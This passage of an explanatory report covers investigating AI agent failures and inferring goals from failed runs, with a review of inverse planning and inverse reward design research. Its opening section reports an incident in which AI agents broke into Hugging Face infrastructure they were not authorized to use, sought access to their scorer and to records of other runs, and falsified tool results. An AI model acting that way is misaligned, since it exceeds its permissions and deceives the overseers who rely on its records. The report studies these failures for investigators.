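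Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' full reasoning and 1.2 million entries from an unauthorized message board the agents had used. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that this set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a larger set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 and traced another six to an agent in the set. This check is useful for anyone who receives a selection of traces, because a selection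 based on one theory of what happened may leave out evidence for another.

To study motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. The model labelled every reason each agent gave. By its labels, 97 agents cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of other runs, and 21 cited helping other agents. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

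Nearly all the agents mentioned both of the leading motives, and the difference between the two depends mostly on how the model ranked them. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully. They add that the two motives were often hard to separate, and that many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful. The sample consists of agents that joined an attack already under way. The agent that first suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials wanted a restricted dataset of earlier test runs, so the motive that started the search may have differed from the one that later spread among the agents.

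Other parts of the agents' reasoning make the scorer explanation more convincing. Many agents were confident that their task was impossible. They had also worked out the secret value they had to submit to pass, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a value obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Someone who knew this and saw only the agents' actions would have had trouble guessing that they were trying to get around one.

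The transcripts also make it unlikely that the agents had lost or misread their instructions. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognized that they were doing something unintended, and they found no agent that had decided the attack was part of the task.

#### Relying on a model to read the transcripts

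Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators could not have read them all in six days. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, classified passages and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could by hand but had to accept much of the model's work without verifying it.

The model missed a large amount of data while preparing one early chart, and in another case it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. This is a serious weakness in a study of motives, because an agent's account of its own aims may be too generous, and a model that adopts the agent's viewpoint will repeat that account.

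GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule this out. They also could not test their conclusions on the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. This meant they could not restart it from earlier points to see which of its stated reasons mattered.

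Around 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had deliberately falsified, usually as small and obvious tests. The investigators looked for signs that agents had also manipulated their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. An investigator would normally trust the record of actions over the agent's description of them, but here the agents had tried to change the record of actions.

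Readers of the published findings can check only some of this. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. They marked the places where they were unsure what an agent meant. In a case as small as the manager's, an investigator could read the whole trace without a model's help and quote every restatement of the task.

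## Inferring a goal from actions that failed

When an agent's written reasoning is missing or unreliable, an investigator still has the record of what the agent did. The main method for inferring a goal from actions is *inverse planning*, which reverses the usual process of choosing actions to reach a goal. The investigator assumes a model of how the agent turns goals into actions, then works out which goal would have made the recorded actions probable.

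Inferring a goal from actions identifies the goal of whoever acted, which in a failed AI run is the pursued goal. The deletion agent's actions, like its written reasoning, may therefore reveal little about whether the manager wanted every dormant account deleted (goal A) or the paying ones kept (goal B).

Failed runs are hard for inverse planning because the simplest models assume agents are good at getting what they want. In an essay on inferring preferences from behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours would conclude that they wanted something else, such as a walk.

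### One move, two conclusions

Suppose an agent in a maze wants one of three gems. The yellow gem is in the open, the blue gem is behind one locked door, and the red gem is behind two. Each key works once. The agent has one key, which it could use to reach more keys. Instead it opens the first of the red gem's doors and gets stuck at the second.

Before this move, an observer thought each of the three gems was equally likely to be the agent's goal. The table shows how the move changes those probabilities under two models of the agent (the probabilities of the move are invented).

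| Goal | Chance of the move if the agent plans only a few steps ahead | Resulting probability | Chance of the move if the agent is competent | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.40 | 80% | 0.05 | 25% |
| Blue | 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 | 25% |
| Yellow | 0.05 | 10% | 0.10 | 50% |

Because the starting probabilities are equal, each result is the chance of the move divided by the total for its column, so red gets 0.40 / 0.50 = 80% under the first model. A short-sighted agent that wants the red gem will often open the nearest door to it. A competent agent that wants the red gem would almost never open that door, because doing so would lock it out. A competent agent that wants the yellow gem also has little reason to open the door, but the yellow gem would remain within reach, so yellow is the more likely goal if the agent is competent.

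An observer who considers the two models equally likely can average the two chances for each gem, which gives red 64%, yellow 21% and blue 14%. These figures depend on the even odds, which the observer can't infer from the move itself.

### Two models of a fallible agent

The usual model of a competent but slightly erratic agent is the *Boltzmann* model. In the version that Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, use for comparison, the agent works out in advance how good every situation is for reaching its goal. It then picks an action with probability

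P(action) ∝ exp(α × value of the action)

where ∝ means "proportional to", and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards. Each step costs one point, so shorter routes are better.

The number α controls how reliably the agent picks the better action. Suppose one step leads toward the goal and another makes the remaining journey two steps longer. The agent is about 55 times as likely to take the better step when α is 2, but only about 1.3 times as likely when α is 0.125. Alanqary and colleagues got these values by fitting the model to people's judgements in two different puzzles.

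A Boltzmann agent sometimes chooses a worse action at random, but it always evaluates its options correctly. The model therefore assigns a low probability to an agent that wants the red gem spending its only key on the first red door, since doing so would leave it stuck.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model the errors as arising in the planning instead. Their agent searches for a route for a while, follows the partial route it has found, and plans again when that route runs out or something unexpected happens. Before each search, it draws a budget, the number of situations it will examine, from a negative binomial distribution that makes very short and very long searches unlikely. With the settings they used to generate imperfect runs, the average budget works out at 38 situations.

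The search is also slightly random. The agent chooses which situation *s* to examine next with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

where f(s, g) is the estimated total cost of reaching goal *g* by way of *s*. That estimate is the cost of getting to *s* plus a rough guess at the distance left, and a larger γ makes the search more random. The rough guess is what gets the agent locked out. If it ignores doors, the red gem looks close from the first red door, and a short search may never take the second door into account.

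### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Calculating the exact probability of each goal would require summing over every plan the agent might have had at every moment, which is far too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, instead keeps a limited set of guesses and updates them as observations come in.

1. Draw a set of guesses (often called particles). Each contains a goal drawn from the starting probabilities and an empty plan, and all have equal weight.
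2. Move every guess forward one step. If its plan still covers the situation, keep the plan. If not, draw a new search budget and extend the plan. Then read off the next action.
3. Multiply each guess's weight by the probability of the actual observation if that guess were true. A guess that expected the agent to turn left loses weight when the agent turns right.
4. If a few guesses now hold nearly all the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones. Then try altering the survivors, either by switching to a goal that looks close to the agent's current position or by replanning from around the point where the guess and the record diverged. A standard acceptance rule (Metropolis-Hastings) decides which alterations to keep.
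5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each observation, then add up the weights of the guesses that share a goal. If the red guesses hold 80% of the total weight, red has a probability of 80%.

Step 4 is particularly useful for failed runs because the algorithm may discard a goal early and need to restore it after the agent changes direction.

The algorithm saves time by planning only as far as the agent seems to have planned. In the gem puzzle, it needed 3.3 seconds of preparation. A Boltzmann method that tried to work out the best action in every situation, for every gem, ran for about 55 minutes without converging. An investigator rarely needs an answer that quickly after a failure, but a real system has far more possible situations than a small maze, so considering all of them would be impractical.

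In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten runs, six of them inefficient or failed, and asked which gem the agent wanted. The algorithm's answers correlated with the average human answers at 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann method that had seen the runs in advance. In one run the agent passed a key it needed and had to go back for it. The Boltzmann method kept favouring the yellow gem even after the agent turned round, because it assigned a fairly high probability to an erratic agent undoing its own moves.

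The algorithm can be much less accurate when its model of the agent is wrong. In a puzzle about stacking lettered blocks into words, it ranked the true goal first 87% of the time after observing three quarters of a run, provided it correctly modelled how the agent estimated distance. When the agent used a cruder estimate than the algorithm assumed, this fell to 43%. On runs by five human players, whose planning method was unknown, the figure was 73% in the word puzzle and 79% in the gem puzzle.

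### Wrong goals, wrong plans and slips

Agents can also fail for reasons other than bad planning. Alanqary and colleagues extended the model to cover three kinds of mistake.

The agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, so the model tracks both an *original goal* and a *current goal*. At each step, a corrupted version of the original goal has a small chance of replacing it as the current goal. Once that happens, the agent has the same chance of recovering at each step. In the word puzzle, the agent might set out to spell "pear" but stack "paer" for a while. A probability of 0.2 per step fit best, so a mix-up would last five steps on average. The agent may also have the right goal but a short-sighted plan, as before, or have a good plan but make a mistake carrying it out, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. The observer tries to infer the original goal despite these errors.

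The distinction between original and current goals resembles what Summer Yue thinks happened to her email agent, which seemed to start with her instruction to wait and then lose it. But the model would need to change to fit that case, because if compaction removes an instruction from the agent's memory, the agent has no particular chance of recovering it at the next step. The original goal is also the agent's own, so if the agent misread the request at the start, its original goal is the misreading.

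How much evidence a run contains also depends on whether the failure came from a mistaken plan or from separate slips. Suppose the deletion agent meant to spare paying customers (goal B), but a single faulty query removed all 80 of their accounts. Under a model that allows only independent slips, each with a chance of say 5%, goal B would require 80 slips and would look almost impossible. Under a model that allows a mistaken plan, one missing condition in the query explains all 80 deletions. An investigator should therefore count decisions rather than deletions, because 80 deletions that follow from one decision are roughly one piece of evidence.

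### What people infer from failed runs

Alanqary and colleagues tested the model against human judgement in two studies. For the gem study, they designed 16 runs. In some, the agent was efficient. In others, it took a few false steps, had to double back for a key, or locked itself out for good. Participants watched an animation of each run and, whenever it paused at set points, picked the gem or gems they thought the agent most likely wanted. They earned more for putting more probability on the true goal. The analysis included 18 of the 20 people recruited.

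In one run, the agent's goal was the red gem, but it used up its key on the first door instead of collecting the two other keys. Participants recognized the goal as soon as that door opened, even though they could see that the agent would never reach the gem. The bounded-planner model also inferred this goal at that point. The Boltzmann model's inference shifted away from red and toward yellow, the only gem still reachable without a key.

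Across all 16 runs, the full model's correlation with the average human answers was 0.87. In this study it covered mistaken plans and actions but not mistaken goals, since "get the red gem" is hard to confuse with anything else. It did slightly worse than the simpler models on runs where the agent only took mistaken actions, but those models did much worse when the plan was bad.

The word study also had 16 runs. Each participant saw ten, and the analysis kept 27 of the 32 participants. When the agent had stacked "paer", participants were already confident that it meant "pear". The Boltzmann model gave higher probability to words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model, which now included mistaken goals, correlated with participants' judgments at 0.86. Surprisingly, the Boltzmann model also matched their judgments well when the agent's plans were short-sighted.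 Alanqary and colleagues suspect this is because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which made a bad plan look much like a slip.

These correlations measure agreement with people, and the researchers chose each model's settings to maximize that agreement. They found that the full model still agreed with people more than the other models did under most other settings. Participants had a much easier task than an investigator does. They knew which three gems or five words could be the goal, and they saw every move in a small, fully visible world.

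Participants could recognize the goal without understanding the mistake. When asked about the last two runs they had seen, they noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the faulty gem runs and 70% of the faulty word runs, but they correctly identified slips as slips only 20% of the time. An investigator could easily identify an agent's goal correctly but misjudge why it failed, so the two findings need separate checks.

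### The same actions fit many goals

All these results depend on an assumption about how agents make mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can confirm this assumption.

Mindermann and Armstrong split a person into a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function represents what the person values. The planner turns those values into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts. To make this as easy as possible, Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

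Even then, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because the person's planner could ignore the reward function and always behave that way. An assistant trying to help such a person has no safe option either. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

The natural reply is that such a planner is silly, and that we should prefer simple explanations. Most of the paper is about why this doesn't work. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then give three explanations that fit any behaviour at all. For the agent stuck in the maze, these would be:

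- It cares about nothing and always makes these moves.
- It values each of these exact moves for its own sake and always does what it values most at that moment.
- It dislikes each of these exact moves and always does what it dislikes most.

The proof that these are about as simple as any explanation can be has two steps. First, any explanation that fits must contain the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. Second, once we have the behaviour, a few lines of code turn it into any of the three explanations above. So each of the three is at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation that fits. (A contrived programming language could make those lines very long, so the result assumes a reasonable one.)

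Another result is more worrying because the explanation isn't obviously silly. Suppose we reverse both the goals and the biases in a sensible account of someone, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in exactly the opposite way. The reversed account predicts identical behaviour and takes very little extra code to describe, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from what they most want to avoid.

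Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the explanation we would accept is much more complicated than the silly ones. They present this as a conjecture, since proving it would require an exact definition of a reasonable explanation. An acceptable explanation has to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what a person will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

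The AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised much the same difficulty under the name *easy goal inference problem*. Given unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations, the problem is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thinks it is wide open, except in narrow settings such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is good enough.

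He also explains why better prediction doesn't solve the problem. A perfect model of a person predicts their mistakes along with everything else. To learn what the person was trying to do, we have to decide which parts of the behaviour to discard as error, and the accuracy of the predictions doesn't help us do that. He adds that we might eventually learn from cognitive science that the question wasn't well defined, which is roughly what Hart thought about aims that nobody had settled.

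#### Mistakes about the agent

Steinhardt and Evans describe more ordinary mistakes. An observer may overestimate what the agent could do or what it knew, or may miss a long-term plan. In one of their simulations, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, an observer that assumes she is rational apart from random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. A second observer, which allows that she might procrastinate, never reaches that conclusion.

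When Alice finally does the work, the first observer attributes her behavior over the whole week to random noise. Its estimate returns to about where it started, despite nine days of evidence.

They also imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who concludes that the person enjoys boring jobs will predict correctly on 99% of days. An observer who understands the real goal but gets a few details wrong could easily predict fewer days correctly.

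An investigator with a good trace can rule out some of these errors. The deletion agent's trace shows that it had seen the subscription column, so we can't explain the 80 deletions by saying it didn't know who was paying. But a trace can't show that the agent planned the way our model assumes.

### How accurate the error model has to be

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that observers can still infer goals if they make further assumptions. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. Behaviour and simplicity alone can't produce that agreement, so people must also share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions*. One example is that the agent wants one of these gems and sometimes fails to look far enough ahead. An observer who accepts this can solve the gem puzzles and rule out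 the three silly explanations.

The assumption also has to be roughly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how accurate it must be. They compare the distance between a person's actual behavior and the observer's model of it with the distance between the person's true reward function and the one the observer infers.

The first result is that, when actions can vary continuously, a model of a person's behaviour can be almost perfect everywhere and still lead to an inferred reward function that is very far from the true one. But the proof requires the person's behaviour to differ from the model on exactly the actions the observer happened to see, which would be an extraordinary coincidence.

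The good result is a limit on the error:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit. The number *c* comes from an assumption (strong log-concavity) that roughly requires each action to become less and less probable as the reward function moves away from the one that best explains it. If very different rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour, as with the person with the boring job, *c* is close to zero and the limit is too loose to be useful. This is why a tiny error in prediction may accompany a huge error about the goal, as Steinhardt and Evans argue.

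Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases, such as overvaluing quick rewards, and with a game in which players land a spacecraft. The ten players tended to crash before reaching the landing pad because they misjudged gravity. An observer who assumed they were good players inferred the wrong target. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the observer's model of them, the inferred target moved steadily toward the true one.

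This is encouraging, but it doesn't answer Mindermann and Armstrong's argument. Hong and colleagues assume that the right model of the person would identify a single reward function. The observer's model in the landing game also improved by moving directly toward the players' recorded behaviour. An investigator who adjusts an error model has no such guide, and may be making the model worse.

Knowing how an AI agent works can supply some of the needed assumptions. Its developers may know how much text it can hold, when it summarizes, and which errors it makes on similar jobs. Rerunning it in new situations can also separate ordinary candidate explanations, as the anti-expert did for the sphere-visiting agent. Reruns can't rule out the perverse explanations, since those fit every situation equally well, but few investigators will worry that an agent wants to preserve every account and always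 does the opposite.

### Failures as extra constraints

In the more recent *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) treat failures as an advantage in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They trained small language models to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier to provide the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing what each model wrote before and after training, assuming that the later text should score higher.

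In their method, a "failure" is a pair of texts that the inferred reward function scores nearly equally or in the wrong order, not a failed run. The method requires the better text in an ordinary pair to score higher by a certain margin, and it requires a larger margin for failures.

Patel and colleagues prove that this shrinks the set of reward functions that fit, and they conclude that it makes the true one easier to identify. The first part is correct, since any function that meets the stricter demand also meets the looser one. The second part doesn't follow. Suppose a reward function scores the better text at least one point higher in every pair, and the new rule demands two points for failures. Doubling all the scores satisfies the rule and leaves every text in the same order. The rule has removed some versions of the function, but it hasn't ruled out a single ranking. (An appendix to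 the paper itself notes that the size of the margin is arbitrary and that one can rescale it together with the reward.)

The stricter margin can still affect which function the training settles on, so it might help in practice. In the experiments, the inferred reward came closer to the true one when the method used toxicity labels to find the failures. Its distance from the true reward fell from 0.709 to 0.628 in one version and from 0.686 to 0.669 in another. Without labels, the distances rose to 0.822 and 0.850, which is worse than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The paper's text says that the label-free method recovered the reward best, but its table contradicts this. The results also varied more between repeated runs in all four versions, although the paper claims that they varied less.

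The label-free versions were nevertheless the best at classifying texts as toxic or not. They got better at predicting but worse at recovering the reward, much as Steinhardt and Evans warned could happen. The method may still be useful, since models retrained on its reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the ordinary method and 4% for the true reward. But the gain in identifying a goal seems to come from the labels, which already contain information about the right answer, and the manager's investigator has nothing comparable.

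A failed run can still be very informative in the ordinary sense. Spending the key ruined the gem run, but it also convinced people that the agent wanted the red gem.

### Language models as goal recognisers

An investigator today would probably give the agent's actions to a language model and ask what the agent was trying to do. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on four standard planning puzzles, including block stacking and package delivery. They gave each model the rules, the starting situation, a list of possible goals (14 on average) and some or all of an agent's actions in order. The model had to assign each goal a probability and name the most likely one, or several if they tied.

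The baseline was a conventional program based on *landmarks*, actions that every route to a goal must include. It picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already in the record. The table shows how often the goals each recogniser named included the true one.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions shown | 50% shown | All shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
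| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

The early lead of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, is less impressive than it looks, because an answer counted as correct if any goal in it was right. Given 10% of the actions, the model named almost five goals on average, while the landmark program usually named one. Given all the actions, GPT-OSS-20B usually named one goal, and that goal was nearly always correct.

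The results for GPT-5.4 are more troubling because it was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests. It did worse when given half the actions than when given a tenth. In the hardest puzzle, where runs averaged 52 actions, it found the goal only 54% of the time even when given all of them. In one block-stacking problem, it was given every action and still worked out the wrong final stack. GPT-4o barely used the evidence. Its explanations often contradicted the probabilities it had just given, and it tended to favour whichever goal came first on the list.

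This test gave the models parts of successful plans, with some actions missing but none mistaken, and the true goal was always on the list. Newer models may do better, but these results don't show whether any model can recognize the goal behind a failed run.

Simple precautions may help with some of these weaknesses. An investigator can ask several times, listing the candidate goals in a different order each time, and see whether the answer changes. A script can work out the state of the database after each query, so the model doesn't have to track it. Gusmão and colleagues also suggest asking the model for its reasoning before its probabilities. They haven't tested this yet, because in their experiment the model gave its explanation after the probabilities, too late to improve them.

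### From the agent's goal to the manager's

Sometimes the pursued goal is also the intended one. If the deletion agent's query had included a condition to exclude paying accounts, but a misspelled column value had kept it from matching any, an investigator using a model that allows for slips would conclude that the agent was pursuing B. But the actions don't show whether the agent got that exception from the manager or added it because most companies would want one, so the investigator would still have to find out where it came from.

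An investigator can learn more about the manager's goal from inverse planning when the actions are her own. Suppose she had once cleaned up the database by hand and left the dormant paying accounts alone. That would be much more likely if she wanted to keep such accounts than if she wanted every dormant account gone. But if her screen showed only free accounts, she would have left the paying ones alone whatever she wanted. The investigator should check what she could see before counting this as evidence for B.

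Writing the request and the test was also an action of hers, and if she wanted B, it failed. To infer her goal from it, we need a model of how people write specifications and what they tend to leave out.

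## Inferring the intended goal from the specification

The manager wrote her request and test while looking at a sample of rows. *Inverse reward design*, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses facts like this. A specification that worked in the situations its author had in mind is good evidence of what she wanted there, but it may be no evidence of what she wanted in situations she never considered.

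*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer who designs a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in. But a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the lawns and paths, so the missing penalty doesn't show that she was indifferent to lava.

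### A model of the author

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she would really value in the environment she is designing for:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

The symbols mean the following:

- w̃ is the reward function she wrote, as a list of weights, such as one for each type of terrain.
- w\* is the list of weights that would express what she wants.
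- M̃ is the environment she had in mind, including how the robot's actions work there.
- ξ is a route the robot might take, and φ(ξ) counts its features, such as the number of steps on grass. Multiplying each count by its weight in w\* and adding up the results gives the route's true value.
- E takes the average over the routes the robot would probably choose in M̃ if it followed w̃.
- β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. At zero she picks one at random, and at high values she almost always picks one of the best.

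The written reward affects this probability only through the behaviour it produces in M̃. If two goals assign the same value to everything the robot could do there, the written reward is equally probable under both, even if they assign different values to lava.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate goal *w*:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the candidate's starting probability, and φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes that the written reward produces in M̃. The normalising term Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w · φ̃) over every reward function the designer could have written, with φ̃ recalculated for the behaviour each function would have produced.

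Dividing by Z(w) keeps a candidate from looking probable just because it assigns a high value to everything. A candidate gains probability only if the written reward serves it well compared with the other rewards the designer could have written.

Z(w) is hard to compute because there may be infinitely many possible reward functions, and predicting the robot's behavior under each one requires solving a planning problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reduces the work by planning once for each reward function and reusing the results for every candidate goal.

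Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. In the first, they sum over a random sample of reward functions instead of all of them. In the second, they work out how the robot would behave in M̃ under the written reward, treat this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The better we think the designer is at writing rewards, the larger β is.

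### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often robots using the method drove onto lava, compared with one that maximised the written reward.

In two versions, the robot had reliable features for the types of terrain it met in training. One tested what happened when the designer had left lava out. In the other, the robot had two sets of sensors that always agreed during training. On the test map, lava registered as grass on one set and as the target on the other, so a robot that relied on the wrong set could treat lava as its destination.

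The other two versions were more realistic. The robot received 50 numbers describing each square, none of which stood for lava. The intended scores were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a reward function directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the known terrains. In the other, a classifier labeled each square as one of those terrains, and the reward depended on the label.

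The robots that used inverse reward design drove onto lava less often than the one that took the reward literally. They reliably avoided lava in the simple versions and did about as well with the raw numbers. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, partly because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The robots avoided lava because the researchers made them plan for the worst of several reward functions that fitted the evidence. Their inference left open whether the designer would dislike lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. That caution may suit a robot that is about to act, but an investigator is trying to find out what somebody wanted. If the specification leaves a question open, the investigator should report it as open and not assume that the author would have objected.

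No real person wrote a reward function for these experiments. The model also assumes that designers make unsystematic mistakes, but people may well forget the same kinds of things repeatedly.

### The manager's request and test

Suppose that, before reading the specification, the investigator assigns probabilities of 0.4 to A (delete every dormant account), 0.4 to B (delete the dormant accounts but keep the paying ones) and 0.2 to C (delete only accounts that their holders had closed). The investigator then estimates how likely the manager would have been to write this request and test under each goal.

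| Goal | Starting probability | Chance of this request and test | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The specification all but rules out C, but leaves A and B exactly level.

A small version of the model shows how such figures could arise. The manager's sample contains ten dormant accounts, none of them paying, and the holders of three have closed them. She could have written one of three specifications: delete dormant accounts, delete dormant accounts except paying ones, or delete closed accounts. Each specification scores one point for every account in the sample that it treats as she wanted, and β is 0.41.

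If she wanted A, either of the specifications about dormant accounts scores 10, and the one about closed accounts scores 3. The chance that she writes the plain request is therefore

exp(4.1) / [exp(4.1) + exp(4.1) + exp(1.23)] ≈ 0.49

The scores are the same if she wanted B, because the sample contained no paying accounts, so the chance is again 0.49. If she wanted C, both specifications about dormant accounts score 3 and the one about closed accounts scores 10, so the chance is about 0.05. The part in square brackets is Z(w), which is easy to compute here because there are only three specifications.

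The evidence against C depends on what was in the sample. If the holders had closed all ten accounts, the manager's request would have worked perfectly on the sample under C as well, so it would not count against C.

The test is weaker evidence for A than it may seem. It fails if even one dormant paying account remains, so taken literally it requires the agent to delete those accounts. But if the manager wanted B, the test would have worked equally well on her sample, and she would have had no reason to notice the problem.

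Mindermann and colleagues describe a similar problem with a flight-booking agent. Its designer wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the right flight from a sample, a $7 nonstop one. The agent never wrongly picks an overnight flight along the way, so she forgets to penalise them, and it later books one. Her reward function shows that she dislikes stopovers, but even a person reading it would struggle to say what she thinks of overnight flights. (Mindermann and colleagues' solution is to ask her to choose between reward functions that differ on the point.)

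#### Combining several specifications

An investigator may have more than one specification from the same person. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment. The method assumes that, given her true goal, each reward function depends only on its own environment. For any candidate goal, we can then multiply the probabilities of the reward functions given that goal, as we would for reports from independent witnesses.

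The manager's request and test aren't independent evidence, because she wrote both from the same sample and both omit paying customers for the same reason. Counting them separately would make the evidence against C look stronger than it is. A request she wrote last year for another database would be closer to independent. If that database contained dormant paying accounts, the request could also help distinguish A from B.

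### Applying the method to written instructions

Most investigators won't compute any of this, but they can follow the same reasoning with a written instruction or a set of tests.

1. List what the author had in view when she wrote the specification, such as sample data, examples, earlier runs and the messages she was answering. Use logs and files where possible, since her memory of what she was thinking about may have changed since the failure.
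2. List what the failed run brought in that was not on the first list. In the deletion case, this is the 80 dormant accounts with paid subscriptions.
3. For each candidate goal, ask how well the specification would have worked on the first list alone. If it would have worked equally well for two candidates, it can't separate them.
4. Treat the author's silence about anything new as weak evidence. If she had no reason to think of it, her failure to mention it reveals very little about what she wanted.
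5. Look for evidence from situations where the new matter did come up, such as the way she treated paying customers before.

What a request leaves out can be strong evidence of what its author wanted if she was looking at the relevant cases when she wrote it. Suppose we add five dormant paying accounts, all still open, to the imaginary sample of ten. Under the same model, the manager would now write the plain three-word request with probability 0.88 if she wanted A and 0.11 if she wanted B. The request is about eight times as probable under A because a manager who wanted B would probably have seen that it deleted the wrong accounts.

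People make similar allowances in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Implicature* uses the term for meaning or implying one thing by saying something else. If a biologist says that some squirrels hibernate, we may take her to mean that not all do, since she could easily have said "all". If someone who knows little about squirrels says it, we may conclude only that he doesn't know about the rest. *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences* (2012) uses this example to show how the implied meaning depends on what the speaker knows.

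Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) modelled this with the same kind of Bayesian reasoning. Their model predicts that an implicature weakens or disappears when the speaker has incomplete knowledge, and it fitted people's judgements well in two experiments. "Delete inactive accounts" would imply "including the paying ones" if the manager knew there were paying ones, but there is no evidence that she did.

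### Assuming too much or too little care

To interpret a specification this way, the investigator has to decide how far ahead its author was thinking. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the reader misjudges this.

They simulate an expert who helps someone forage for mushrooms. The expert can give an instruction ("pick this one") or a description ("blue ones are bad"), and chooses whichever gives the forager the best results:

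value of the utterance = value in this patch + (H − 1) × expected value in future patches

H is the expert's *horizon*. When H is 1, the expert cares only about the patch in front of them, and often gives an instruction or exaggerates a description. When H is above 2, the expert uses only descriptions, which remain useful elsewhere.

A forager who knows the horizon can work backwards from the expert's words to the value of each kind of mushroom. But when the expert was thinking only about the current patch and the forager assumed a longer horizon, the forager overgeneralised and did worse in new patches than one who took the words at face value. Sumers and colleagues solve this by having the forager treat the horizon as unknown and infer it together with the values. This makes the forager's conclusions more cautious but avoids the overgeneralisation. They tested all this only in simulations,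 without human speakers.

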